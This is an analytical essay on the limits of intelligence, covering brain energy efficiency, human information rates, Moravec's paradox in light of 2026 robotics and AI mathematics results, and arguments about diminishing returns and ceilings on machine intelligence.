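The brain uses about 20 watts. If its synapses, the junctions between neurons, handle about 10¹⁵ signals a second, each signal uses 20 ÷ 10¹⁵, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That is nearly seven million times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. But the number of signals is uncertain. If 10¹⁴ synapses each handled one signal every two seconds, each signal would use 20 times as much energy. The calculation also assumes that synapses use all of the brain's energy, although some of it goes to other things.

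Direct measurements give a smaller but still huge gap. In 1998 Laughlin and two colleagues estimated that passing one bit across a synapse in a blowfly's eye takes about 10,000 molecules of ATP, the cell's fuel. At about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per molecule, that is about 280,000 times Landauer's minimum. *Life's Energy and Information* cites estimates that the cell's machinery for building proteins, by contrast, operates fairly close to the minimum.

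### Cannell's argument and the replies

Yudkowsky said the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell argued that such comparisons greatly exaggerate the gap, because a synapse does much more than erase one bit. He gave three reasons for his estimate that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the efficiency limit for a computer of its size.

The first is reliability. At Landauer's minimum, heat flips a bit almost half the time. Cannell calculated that a reliable bit needs up to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, roughly 50 times the minimum.

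Cannell also accounted for precision. A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. If *N* particles carry the result, their number varies randomly by about √*N*, so distinguishing 256 levels takes tens of thousands of particles. Cannell estimated about 100,000, and his critics put the resulting energy at about 10⁻¹⁵ joules per multiplication. For the whole brain, he estimated 0.1 to 1 watt.

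Finally, Cannell added the wiring. He modelled a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that must each use energy to pass a bit to the next. On this model, the brain's wiring needs at least another 0.1 to 1 watt. He took the brain's actual power as about 10 watts, which left little room for improvement.

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil answered each point. Holding a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to use many particles. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, or one part in 19,000 of Cannell's figure. Moving a bit need not use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any.

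Cannell replied that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and that the brain is one of them. It is reasonable to claim that machines that recover this energy may never be practical, but that claim is about engineering and no longer about the laws of physics.

The wiring argument failed even for ordinary cables. In a prize contest on Cannell's essay, a commenter named spxtr calculated the heat lost in 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable. If 1 watt goes in, 0.094 watts come out, and the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second. At that rate, it loses about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10. The cable is far too thick for a chip or a brain, but it shows that the minimum is not a law of nature.

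Steven Byrnes, a physicist, explained that the tile model is wrong because voltage rises almost simultaneously along the whole of a short wire, so no tile has to copy a bit from its neighbour. The contest's organizer, a layman who had been sympathetic to Cannell, concluded in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that the model was "likely invalid".

The critics have the better case on what physics allows, but Cannell may still be roughly right about neurons, for reasons other than his argument about tiles. A neuron cannot recover the energy of a spike, because the ions have already flowed through the membrane and the cell must pump them back. The brain could therefore be about as efficient as nervous tissue can be and still use hundreds of thousands of times the energy that some other kind of mind would need.

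### Efficiency is not capability

Even a perfectly efficient brain need not be very intelligent. Efficiency is the amount of work a system does per joule, while capability also depends on how many joules it gets and how it uses them. For example, Cannell calculated that a computer equivalent to the brain, running a thousand times faster at the same efficiency, would need about 10 kilowatts. It would do nearly three years of thinking in a day.

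Selection for energy efficiency can even limit capability. *Energy-efficient population coding constrains network size of a neuronal array system* describes how a smaller neuron uses less energy but sends a less reliable signal. When food was scarce, the animals that left the most descendants were probably not those whose neurons carried the most information. An animal with unlimited food could support thicker axons and more frequent spikes.

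Commenters on DaemonicSigil's reply made a similar point about machines, which can have much larger power supplies than brains. They argued that if chips can't become more efficient, people can build more of them, or perhaps grow large masses of brain tissue. Cannell answered that expanding production takes years and a lot of money. That could slow the rise in capability, but it doesn't cap it. More hardware may bring only modest gains, though. In Yudkowsky's example of searching a tree with two options at each step, having a thousand times as many neurons allows a search only ten steps deeper.

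Cannell's essay also sets aside what he calls software efficiency, which is how well the brain's learned methods suit the tasks that matter. The limits on axons and spikes apply to everyone, so they cannot explain why some people are much more intelligent than average.

### Ten bits a second

The brain seems slow when measured by what people do. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. For example, a fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits a second.

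Tasks with little movement give similar results. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so a champion who studied one for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded took in about 12 bits a second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" gives higher figures for reading and speech, at 28 to 45 bits a second, but suggests that the true rate for speech is lower. By contrast, it estimates that the 6 million cones in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

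Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits about 10 bits a second, as much as a person's entire behaviour. Slow or noisy neurons therefore do not explain why behaviour is so slow. The cause must lie in how the brain combines its neurons.

Critics object to what the measure leaves out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that it counts only differences that matter to the task, so pressing the right key slightly harder adds nothing. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* criticizes earlier evidence for a constant rate because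 it came from simple choices between separate options, and proposes measuring how people respond to surprises while following a moving target.

Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculated that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second. It assumed 14 groups of joints, each in one of ten positions, recorded ten times a second. This overstates the rate because it treats every position as equally likely and independent of the last, when an elbow that was bent a tenth of a second ago is probably still bent. Zheng and Meister avoid the same mistake by not treating every key on the keyboard as equally likely.

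A more basic problem with using this measure to judge intelligence is that it doesn't reflect how hard a choice is. A chess player choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits. A beginner who moves after five seconds therefore produces about one bit a second, and a grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes produces less than a hundredth of that. The grandmaster's move is far better, but by this measure it contains no more information. A much more intelligent species might also act at 10 bits a second but make better choices.

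The estimate raises the question of why people follow only one train of thought at a time, although the eyes and ears process thousands of signals at once. Markus Meister told Scientific American that the estimate would be less puzzling if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. A shortage of neurons is not an obvious explanation for this limit, since the human prefrontal cortex has as many neurons as 5,000 fruit flies, and each fly can navigate, feed and court.

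Zheng and Meister suggest that people think about one thing at a time because the first brains steered small animals towards food, and an animal can go in only one direction at a time. Human thought may have inherited that arrangement, even though a chess player who could examine many lines of play at once would have a great advantage. If so, the restriction is closer to a local optimum than to a limit on nervous tissue. But nobody has found the mechanism that causes it. Anthony Zador, who also described the genomic bottleneck, told Scientific American that neural engineering might never get around the limit, and that no one really knows why it exists.

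## What is hard for machines as evidence of what evolution optimized

Nobody can calculate from physics how good reasoning could be, but people can compare their own reasoning with a machine's. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skill at perceiving and moving. He thought this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, arose because evolution had perfected seeing and moving but had barely begun to improve abstract thought. If he was right, human reasoning is far from the best possible, partly because it is so new.

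*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes how researchers were shocked in the early 1970s when they attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs performed about as well as first-year college students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. By 1991, two desk-sized computers ranked among the world's top 100 chess players, but the machines built to find and move real chess pieces were complicated and unreliable.

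### From the age of an ability to its room for improvement

Moravec argued that large parts of the brain had become efficiently organized for seeing and moving because our ancestors' survival depended on them for hundreds of millions of years. In 1988 he called people "prodigious olympians in perceptual and motor areas", so good that they make the difficult look easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he thought it isn't very hard but seems so because people do it badly.

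His argument has four premises:

1. Seeing and moving are far older than abstract reasoning.
2. Selection has acted for longer on older abilities.
3. The longer selection acts on an ability, the nearer the ability comes to its best possible form.
4. The nearer an ability is to its best possible form, the harder it is for engineers to match.

The first three premises imply that reasoning has more room for improvement than seeing or moving. The fourth adds the prediction that engineers will match human reasoning before they match human seeing or moving. If they do, that supports the argument only to the extent that nothing else would have produced the same result.

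Premise 3 needs qualifying. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, adds that an ability must also have mattered a great deal for fitness. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil attributes this to weak selection, since an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species communicates badly. He also notes that extra time would add nothing if evolution had found the best design early. Nor does a long history guarantee the best design, since *E. coli* has had one and its ability to sense food is still imperfect.

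Premise 4 is doubtful wherever engineers can use a different design. Animals have had legs for hundreds of millions of years, but a car on a good road outruns all of them. The premise is more plausible for a machine that has to work as people do, with two hands in a cluttered kitchen.

### Robots and mathematics in late 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed for decades to settle. Robots also improved quickly, but the best still fail at ordinary housework.

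Their most impressive result came from a trial that Google DeepMind ran with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working car production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of loose bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), it succeeded 96% of the time, with one AI model tracking the work and another moving the arms and hands. The trial was a proof of concept, and Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made. A 96% success rate means that one attempt in 25 fails, which is a lot on a production line.

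The model that moved the arms did worse on some other jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts, took down a hanging mug in 75% and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%. An earlier model managed 0%, 29% and 0%.

General-purpose language models can control robots too. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), they operated a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing melodies on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none of them ended an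 attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

Results from tests on real robots are similar. The robotics company XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports an average success rate of 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for OpenAI's previous model two months earlier. The new model unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts.

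The broad contrast that Moravec described therefore still exists. A machine can prove a theorem that no mathematician could, but it fails at putting away laundry, which a child can do. The details of the robot results fit his explanation less well. Every model in Artificial Analysis's test walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. By his explanation, walking should have been harder to match than grasping with hands, because walking on legs is much older.

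Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. A language model's success with a robot may therefore be partly due to other software. This matters for judging language models but much less for judging Moravec's explanation, because a machine is doing the walking whether the language model or the controller moves the joints.

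Recent progress in robotics has also been uneven. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot tests into an index of how likely each system is to beat a fixed reference system. On precision tasks, the leading system's odds did not measurably improve between August 2025 and August 2026, then rose 21-fold in three months. Because robots can improve this quickly while human hands stay the same, the year without progress was poor evidence of how well evolution had optimized hands.

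### Whether the tasks are a fair sample

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. A proper test would compare how hard each task in a fair sample is for people and for AI. Researchers instead talk about the tasks that interest them, such as playing soccer, which is easy for people and hard for AI, or searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for AI. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe or measuring how bright a picture is, and say little about tasks that are hard for both, like picking hit songs or predicting share prices.

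Leaving out these two groups can create a correlation where none exists. If 100 tasks include 25 that are easy for both people and AI, 25 that are hard for both, 25 that are easy only for people, and 25 that are easy only for AI, then difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are unrelated. After removing the 50 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, the two kinds of difficulty have a perfect negative correlation. An earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, similarly holds that they are unrelated, not opposite.

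This is a good objection to the popular rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. Moravec's evolutionary argument can still hold, because it is a comparison of old abilities with new ones, not a claim that every difficult task is easy for a machine. But the result of the comparison depends on which new abilities we include. Moravec was impressed by programs such as STRIPS, which in the 1970s planned how to stack blocks. Narayanan points out that such programs worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules and failed on real-world problems, where reasoning needs common sense.

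Narayanan suggested in January 2026 that the main obstacle to machine reasoning may be a lack of feedback. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves won, but nobody can tell an AI immediately and accurately which of a million legal arguments are good. That autumn's results in mathematics show that machine reasoning now extends far beyond board games. They also fit his suggestion, since a computer can check a proof. Mathematics may have been easier for machines than law or management because it offers better feedback, even though all three are recent in evolutionary terms.

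### Data, hardware and investment

Machines may also be better at mathematics than at housework because they have more data to learn from. People have written down a lot of mathematics but have kept no similar record of how their hands move. Investment also has an effect. Narayanan notes that industry spends a lot on making web search and similar tools faster, cheaper and more effective.

Robots do improve with more data. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence managed both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations. A person gives these demonstrations by steering the robot through a task hundreds of times, and a model then learns to imitate the movements. So the robot's body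 was already good enough for both tasks when a person controlled it.

Someone who accepts Moravec's explanation can reply that machines' need for so many demonstrations is a sign of how good the brain is. Erdil estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, which comes to 10²³ to 10²⁵ over about the first 30 years of life. Leading AI systems use more computation than this and far more data, yet people still do many things better. Erdil concludes that the brain must have better methods for those tasks, and he expects these to be old tasks that mattered for fitness.

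The conclusion about better methods is convincing, but it doesn't apply only to old abilities. A child learns to talk after hearing a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs, so the brain's advantage in learning from little data extends to language, which is recent. Perhaps evolution perfected a general way of learning long before anyone spoke, and language benefits from it. If so, abstract reasoning may benefit too.

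Moravec put great weight on hardware, arguing in a later paper that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster computers. In a debate with him (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Robin Hanson objected that ability need not follow computing power in fields where the limit is knowledge. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a document from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, had raised a similar doubt, warning that the ideas of the time might not produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power.

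The history of computer vision mostly supports Moravec on hardware, but in a way that weakens his evolutionary explanation. Narayanan notes that researchers developed most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s. Object recognition improved dramatically only around 2012, when researchers began running these methods on graphics chips. Vision had been difficult largely because computers were too slow. Such slow computers would have failed to match human vision even if evolution had designed the eye and brain rather badly.

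Limited computing power explains less of the remaining difficulty. Erdil estimates that a single H100, a widely used AI chip, has about as much raw processing power as a human brain, yet robots still can't do the laundry. They must need better methods, better data or better bodies.

### Abilities that machines mastered out of order

If an ability's evolutionary age determined how hard it is for machines, they should have mastered the youngest abilities first. Language fits this prediction poorly. Speech is very young compared with sight, but computers could not converse fluently on almost any subject until the 2020s, although they could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s. Erdil replies that fluent chatbots still arrived before robots that can work on their own. Chess came first, language second and motor control last, as Moravec's explanation predicts.

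Vision does not fit that order. Erdil says that in the 2010s computers learned to identify objects in photographs as well as people do, before they could hold a good conversation. Moravec reported in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that computers could read text, recognize speech and follow faces even earlier, by about 2000.

Labelling a photograph is only a small part of seeing. Animals mainly use their eyes to guide their bodies through changing surroundings, and machines are still worse than animals at that. But if "seeing" is redefined to mean only what machines have not yet mastered, the prediction that seeing is hard for machines could never be proved wrong.

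A better reply is that language may have been hard for machines for decades because most of what it depends on is old. Understanding a sentence takes common sense about objects, places and other people, and much of that knowledge evolved long ago. Moravec said something similar about reasoning. He called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and thought it was effective only because much older knowledge supports it. But this creates a problem for his conclusion. If reasoning mostly puts old machinery to a new use, its recent origin no longer shows that it has great room for improvement. Narayanan goes further and suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill at all.

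### Age, computation and distance from a limit

Discussions of the paradox often treat three properties of an ability as one: how old it is, how much computation it takes, and how near people are to the best possible performance. A few examples show that they can differ:

| Ability | Age | Computation a machine needs | How near people are to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting single photons | About 500 million years | Almost none | Very near, in the rod cells |
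| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | A few thousand years | Very little | Very far |
| Predicting share prices | A few hundred years | A lot, for little gain | Probably near |
| Handling loose laundry | Tens of millions of years, for grasping hands | A lot | Unknown |

Rod cells are a counterexample to premise 4. They are old and near a physical limit, since they can detect single photons, but engineers have built cameras that do the same. Predicting share prices is the opposite case. The task is very recent, but prices already reflect most of what traders know, so even a far more intelligent mind might do only slightly better than a good analyst.

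Multiplication best illustrates Moravec's point. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, and ten trillion to imitate the whole brain. Yet a person may take a second to multiply two single digits. William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873, but every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer passed a billion places. Evolution evidently left the brain with no efficient way to apply its computing capacity to arithmetic. The brain may be just as inefficient at some other kinds of abstract thought, but arithmetic needs unusually little computation, and nobody knows how much is needed to plan a hunt or invent a theory.

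In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec allowed that existing computers might be fast enough for reasoning, but called the same idea "preposterous" for sensing, because ears and eyes take in megabytes of raw data every second. This explains well why perception was so hard for the computers of his time, and the explanation depends on the quantity of data rather than on how well evolution had designed the senses.

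Erdil also suggests that the less people differ in an ability after the same amount of training, the more thoroughly selection has refined it. He expects the best mathematicians to be perhaps ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism to be ten times as efficient. A commenter on his essay compared running with chess. The fastest marathon took about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk the distance in about nine, or 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as much thinking time as a champion would hardly ever win.

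This test does not depend on what engineers have built, but its results depend on how performance is scored. Counting wins can make small differences look large, since a small difference in skill decides most chess games, and an ordinary person would also lose every marathon to the champion. IQ scores do not solve this problem, because the scale has no true zero and so cannot show that one person is twice as intelligent as another. Wide differences in reasoning could also persist because selection on it was weak or because its drawbacks cancelled its benefits, regardless of how recently it evolved.

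## Whether any mind could be far more intelligent than humans

People who think no mind could be far more intelligent than a human usually point to limits that apply to every mind. Some tasks have a best possible answer, and no mind can predict some events far ahead. Other problems may take too long to compute, and extra intelligence may bring diminishing benefits. But such a limit supports a human-level ceiling only if it lies close to what people can already do.

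### Tasks with a best possible answer

No mind can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. Correct play in checkers also ends in a draw, as Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved by computer in 2007. Marion Tinsley, who dominated checkers for decades, lost only a handful of serious games in more than 40 years, so the best human player was close to the limit.

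If most tasks were like checkers, which the best humans play almost perfectly, humans would be near the limit for any mind. Chess is different, since programs now easily beat the world champion. Mathematics has no best possible result, because there are always more theorems to prove.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals implies a maximum. Their measure adds up an agent's success in every environment that a computer could simulate, with more weight on simpler ones, and the total cannot exceed 1. Hutter described an agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, which considers every program that could explain what it has observed. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need unlimited computing power. It is also unknown how far below its score humans would fall.

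### Events too chaotic to predict

In a chaotic system, small errors of measurement grow exponentially. If errors double every *τ* days, a forecast that starts with an error *δ* stays within a tolerable error Δ for

*T* = *τ* log₂(Δ/*δ*)

Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the initial measurements are 32 times as accurate as the forecast needs to be. The forecast is then good for ten days. Making every measurement another 32 times as accurate adds only ten more. Real forecasts are harder to extend because errors in small features, such as single clouds, grow much faster, and meteorologists generally think detailed forecasts cannot reach much beyond two weeks.

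Missing information about the atmosphere limits how well any mind can predict the weather, however intelligent it is. But an unaided person is far from this limit. Someone looking at the sky can say little about the weather the day after tomorrow, while computer forecasts are useful for a week or more. Unaided people may be closer to the limit when they predict share prices.

An agent can also achieve many goals without long forecasts. A cyclist cannot predict each gust of wind but stays upright by correcting for it. A mind that reacts faster doesn't need to predict as far ahead, so chaos limits its ability to achieve goals less than its ability to forecast.

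### Problems too costly to compute

3-SAT is a standard example of a problem that seems to need too much computation. The task is to set *n* true-or-false variables so that they meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ steps. With 300 variables, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe.

Until October 2026, many computer scientists accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that the steps any method needs to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grow exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it that month, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published another refutation, and one of its internal models had found the main algorithm without human input. So one of the best-known supposed limits on all minds does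 not exist.

The refutation does not make every large problem practical, because the number of steps can grow more slowly than any exponential and still be enormous. For example, a method that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* variables would need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 variables. A computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish.

Nobody yet knows whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes a report that the odds of an answer before 2028 rose on prediction markets from 5% to more than 50% within a week. If P does not equal NP, there are some problems that no mind could solve quickly in every case.

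People have already reached one such limit. Suppose an organizer wants to split a crowd into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number of separated pairs. Later work showed that if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, achieving a better guarantee is as hard as solving 3-SAT. OpenAI released an AI proof of that conjecture on October 6, 2026, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*. So unless P equals NP, no mind will ever find a fast method with a better guarantee than Goemans and Williamson's.

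That limit applies only to the hardest possible crowds, and a cleverer method could still do better on the crowds people actually meet. Goemans and Williamson's method also runs on a computer, and an unaided person could not split a thousand people nearly as well. Most limits on computation are far above what people can do in their heads. Programs routinely solve 3-SAT problems from industry with many thousands of variables, while most people cannot solve one with a few dozen.

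### Diminishing returns to added intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the argument from diminishing returns, though Yudkowsky opposes it. In the scenario he calls an "intelligence fizzle", machines become able to improve themselves but gain little from it. According to this argument, most problems require searching a space of possibilities that grows exponentially, so performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A machine that invests work *w* in improving itself gets back log(*w*). If it reinvests that, it gets log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on.

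If the return is the natural logarithm of the amount invested, an initial investment of *w* = 1,000 returns 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In Yudkowsky's scenario, engineers could build a machine equal to the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would achieve less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

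But a logarithm has no maximum. Suppose each doubling of a chess program's speed adds 60 points to its rating. Ten doublings would make it about 1,000 times as fast and add 600 points, enough to score about 97% against the original. Logarithmic returns make progress harder but don't put a ceiling on it, and nothing in the formula makes the human level special.

How much a machine gains by improving itself depends on how many further improvements each one makes possible. Yudkowsky compares this with *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If each improvement leads to *k* more of the same size, and *k* is less than 1, the total is

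1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

At *k* = 0.5, the machine's total gain is twice the first improvement, and at *k* = 0.9 it is ten times. If *k* is 1 or more, the improvements continue until something else stops them. So the machine gains something even if its improvements die out, and engineers could keep improving it themselves.

### What human evolution implies about returns

Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle comes partly from human evolution. If each equal gain in intelligence needed ten times as much effort as the one before, evolution should have taken about ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But dating *Australopithecus* to roughly three million years ago, *Homo erectus* to two million and *Homo sapiens* to 300,000 gives intervals of 1 million and 1.7 million years. Yudkowsky infers that large gains did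 not become exponentially harder to find.

He adds that people invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. A machine could use its discoveries to improve its own hardware and methods, so he expects it to progress much faster than humanity did.

Yudkowsky himself calls the short version of the fossil argument "incredibly oversimplified". Time is a poor measure of evolutionary effort, since brain size stayed level for about 800,000 years of the later interval. Fossils also do not show whether the two gains in intelligence were equal. Without a common scale for those gains, the comparison can only rule out very steeply diminishing returns.

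The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on these questions, gives more credit to culture. In his view, humans overtook other apes mainly because they could share and accumulate inventions, so human success is weak evidence about what a better brain can achieve alone. Yudkowsky attributes to him a middle position, in which *k* is only slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the whole economy. Growth would still become very fast by current standards, since Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually take between a month and a year to double in size.

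Paul Christiano raised another objection in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting the ancestors of chimpanzees for skill at science or technology. Once learning from others became valuable, selection favoured a different set of abilities, which could improve quickly because selection had not previously acted on them much. AI developers aim at useful abilities from the start, so AI need not make a jump like the one from chimpanzees to humans.

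Another problem is bias, which Yudkowsky discusses in a section of his paper. Only a species that became intelligent can study its own history. If evolution got stuck on nearly every planet, the rare intelligent species would still look back on fairly steady progress and might conclude that progress is easy.

These objections seriously weaken Yudkowsky's forecast of how quickly machines could improve. They give less support to the idea of a universal ceiling, because none of them shows why returns would collapse at the point where human evolution happened to stop. The difficulty of feeding and raising a child with a larger brain is a reason for evolution to stop there, but it does not apply to machines.

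### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a human-level limit without supposing that problems get harder. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that any mind can understand. His case has roughly four steps:

1. A universal computer can perform any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory.
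2. The ability to create explanations is also universal once a mind has it at all.
3. Humans have it, as their explanations of stars and atoms show.
4. Other minds can therefore surpass humans only in speed and memory, and people can add both with machines.

Step 1 rests on the theory of computation that Alan Turing founded in 1936, but no comparable theory supports Step 2. Humans have explained far more than our ancestors needed to know, but there could still be a limit to what we can explain.

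Even if all four steps are right, the conclusion does not rule out minds far more intelligent than humans in the sense used here. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any program, but at one operation a second, they would need about 32 million years to do what a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. Deutsch's universality concerns what people could understand eventually, while achieving goals usually involves a deadline, as when a doctor must diagnose a patient in time to save them.

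Extra memory is not always easy to add. A notebook stores facts, but a person can think about only a few of them at once. Some explanations might have too many connected parts for anyone to grasp as a whole, even if each part were understandable.

### Truths closed to human minds

Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Colin McGinn take nearly the opposite view from Deutsch. Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond human minds. He compares humans to rats, which can learn many mazes but not one where the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Humans are also animals with a particular kind of brain, so he expects them to have limits too.

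In 1989, McGinn defined a mind as cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. People know their experiences by introspection, which reveals nothing about neurons, and they know neurons by perception, which never reveals an experience. McGinn argued that neither source, nor any inference from them, could supply the concept that connects experiences to neurons.

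Physicists have formed concepts, such as the quantum field, that resemble nothing people perceive or feel, so McGinn may underestimate what inference can do. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a rat doesn't understand the question about prime numbers, while people can at least state the questions they supposedly cannot answer. The difference is real, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to understand the answer.

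If Chomsky and McGinn are right, the ceiling is on human minds only. McGinn allowed that a differently built mind might easily understand the link between brain and consciousness. Cognitive closure would therefore strengthen the case for much greater intelligence, because another mind could surpass people in what it understands as well as in speed. Long failure to solve a problem is poor evidence of closure, though. People have failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, but they can't tell from that whether a proof is beyond them or only very hard to find.

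### What an engineered mind escapes

In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, James Miles uses human evolution to argue that there is a limit to how intelligent other minds can be. He builds on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted language among the major transitions in the history of life. According to Miles, smarter animals are better cheats, so their groups have to stay small, and this normally keeps intelligence low. Language let humans form huge groups based on shared ideas. But once culture held groups together, he claims, natural selection had nothing left to act on and intelligence stopped rising. He concludes that any species elsewhere in the universe would stop at about the same level.

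The claim that selection stopped is wrong. Selection continues as long as people with different genes have different numbers of children, whatever holds their societies together, and the genetic scores in ancient West Eurasia and modern Iceland kept changing. Miles's reasoning would in any case apply only to minds that evolve. Most of the limits on ancestral brains do not apply to a mind that engineers build:

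| Limit on ancestral brains | Position of an engineered mind |
|---|---|
| Power from each day's food | Escapes it |
| Size of the skull | Escapes it |
| Width of the birth canal | Escapes it |
| Long childhood and short life | Mostly escapes it |
| Slow signals in axons | Escapes it, up to the speed of light |
| No way to copy what a brain has learned | Escapes it |
| Cost of energy | Keeps it, on a larger budget |
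| Need for data | Keeps it |
| Laws of physics | Keeps them |
| Selection for leaving descendants | Replaces it with whatever training rewards |

A brain runs on about 20 watts, while a one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The skull and the birth canal limit the size of a brain, but a data centre has no such limits. Its size does not slow it down much, because an electronic signal can cross a 300-metre building in two microseconds, far less time than a nerve signal needs to cross a brain. Switches and chips add delays, but the data centre still has a large speed advantage.

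Human experts spend some 25 years growing up and training, and then have only a few decades to work. A trained machine lasts as long as somebody keeps a copy, and thousands of copies can work at the same time. But identical copies share blind spots, so a thousand of them are less useful than a thousand equally able systems with different training.

Energy still costs money, and generating it requires power stations. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but it is so far below what brains use that it leaves enormous room for greater efficiency. The supply of data may be a tighter limit. Even a perfect reasoner cannot deduce a fact that its evidence leaves open, and a trial of whether a drug prevents deaths over five years takes five years no matter who designs it. A more intelligent mind could choose better experiments and learn more from each result, but it would still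 have to wait for the experiments to finish.

Replacing natural selection with training mainly affects which abilities develop. Training can directly reward mathematical skill, which did little for a forager's fitness. But training improves what its designers manage to score. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky said the latest methods should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". A mathematical proof is easy to test, but judgement about which research project to start is not.

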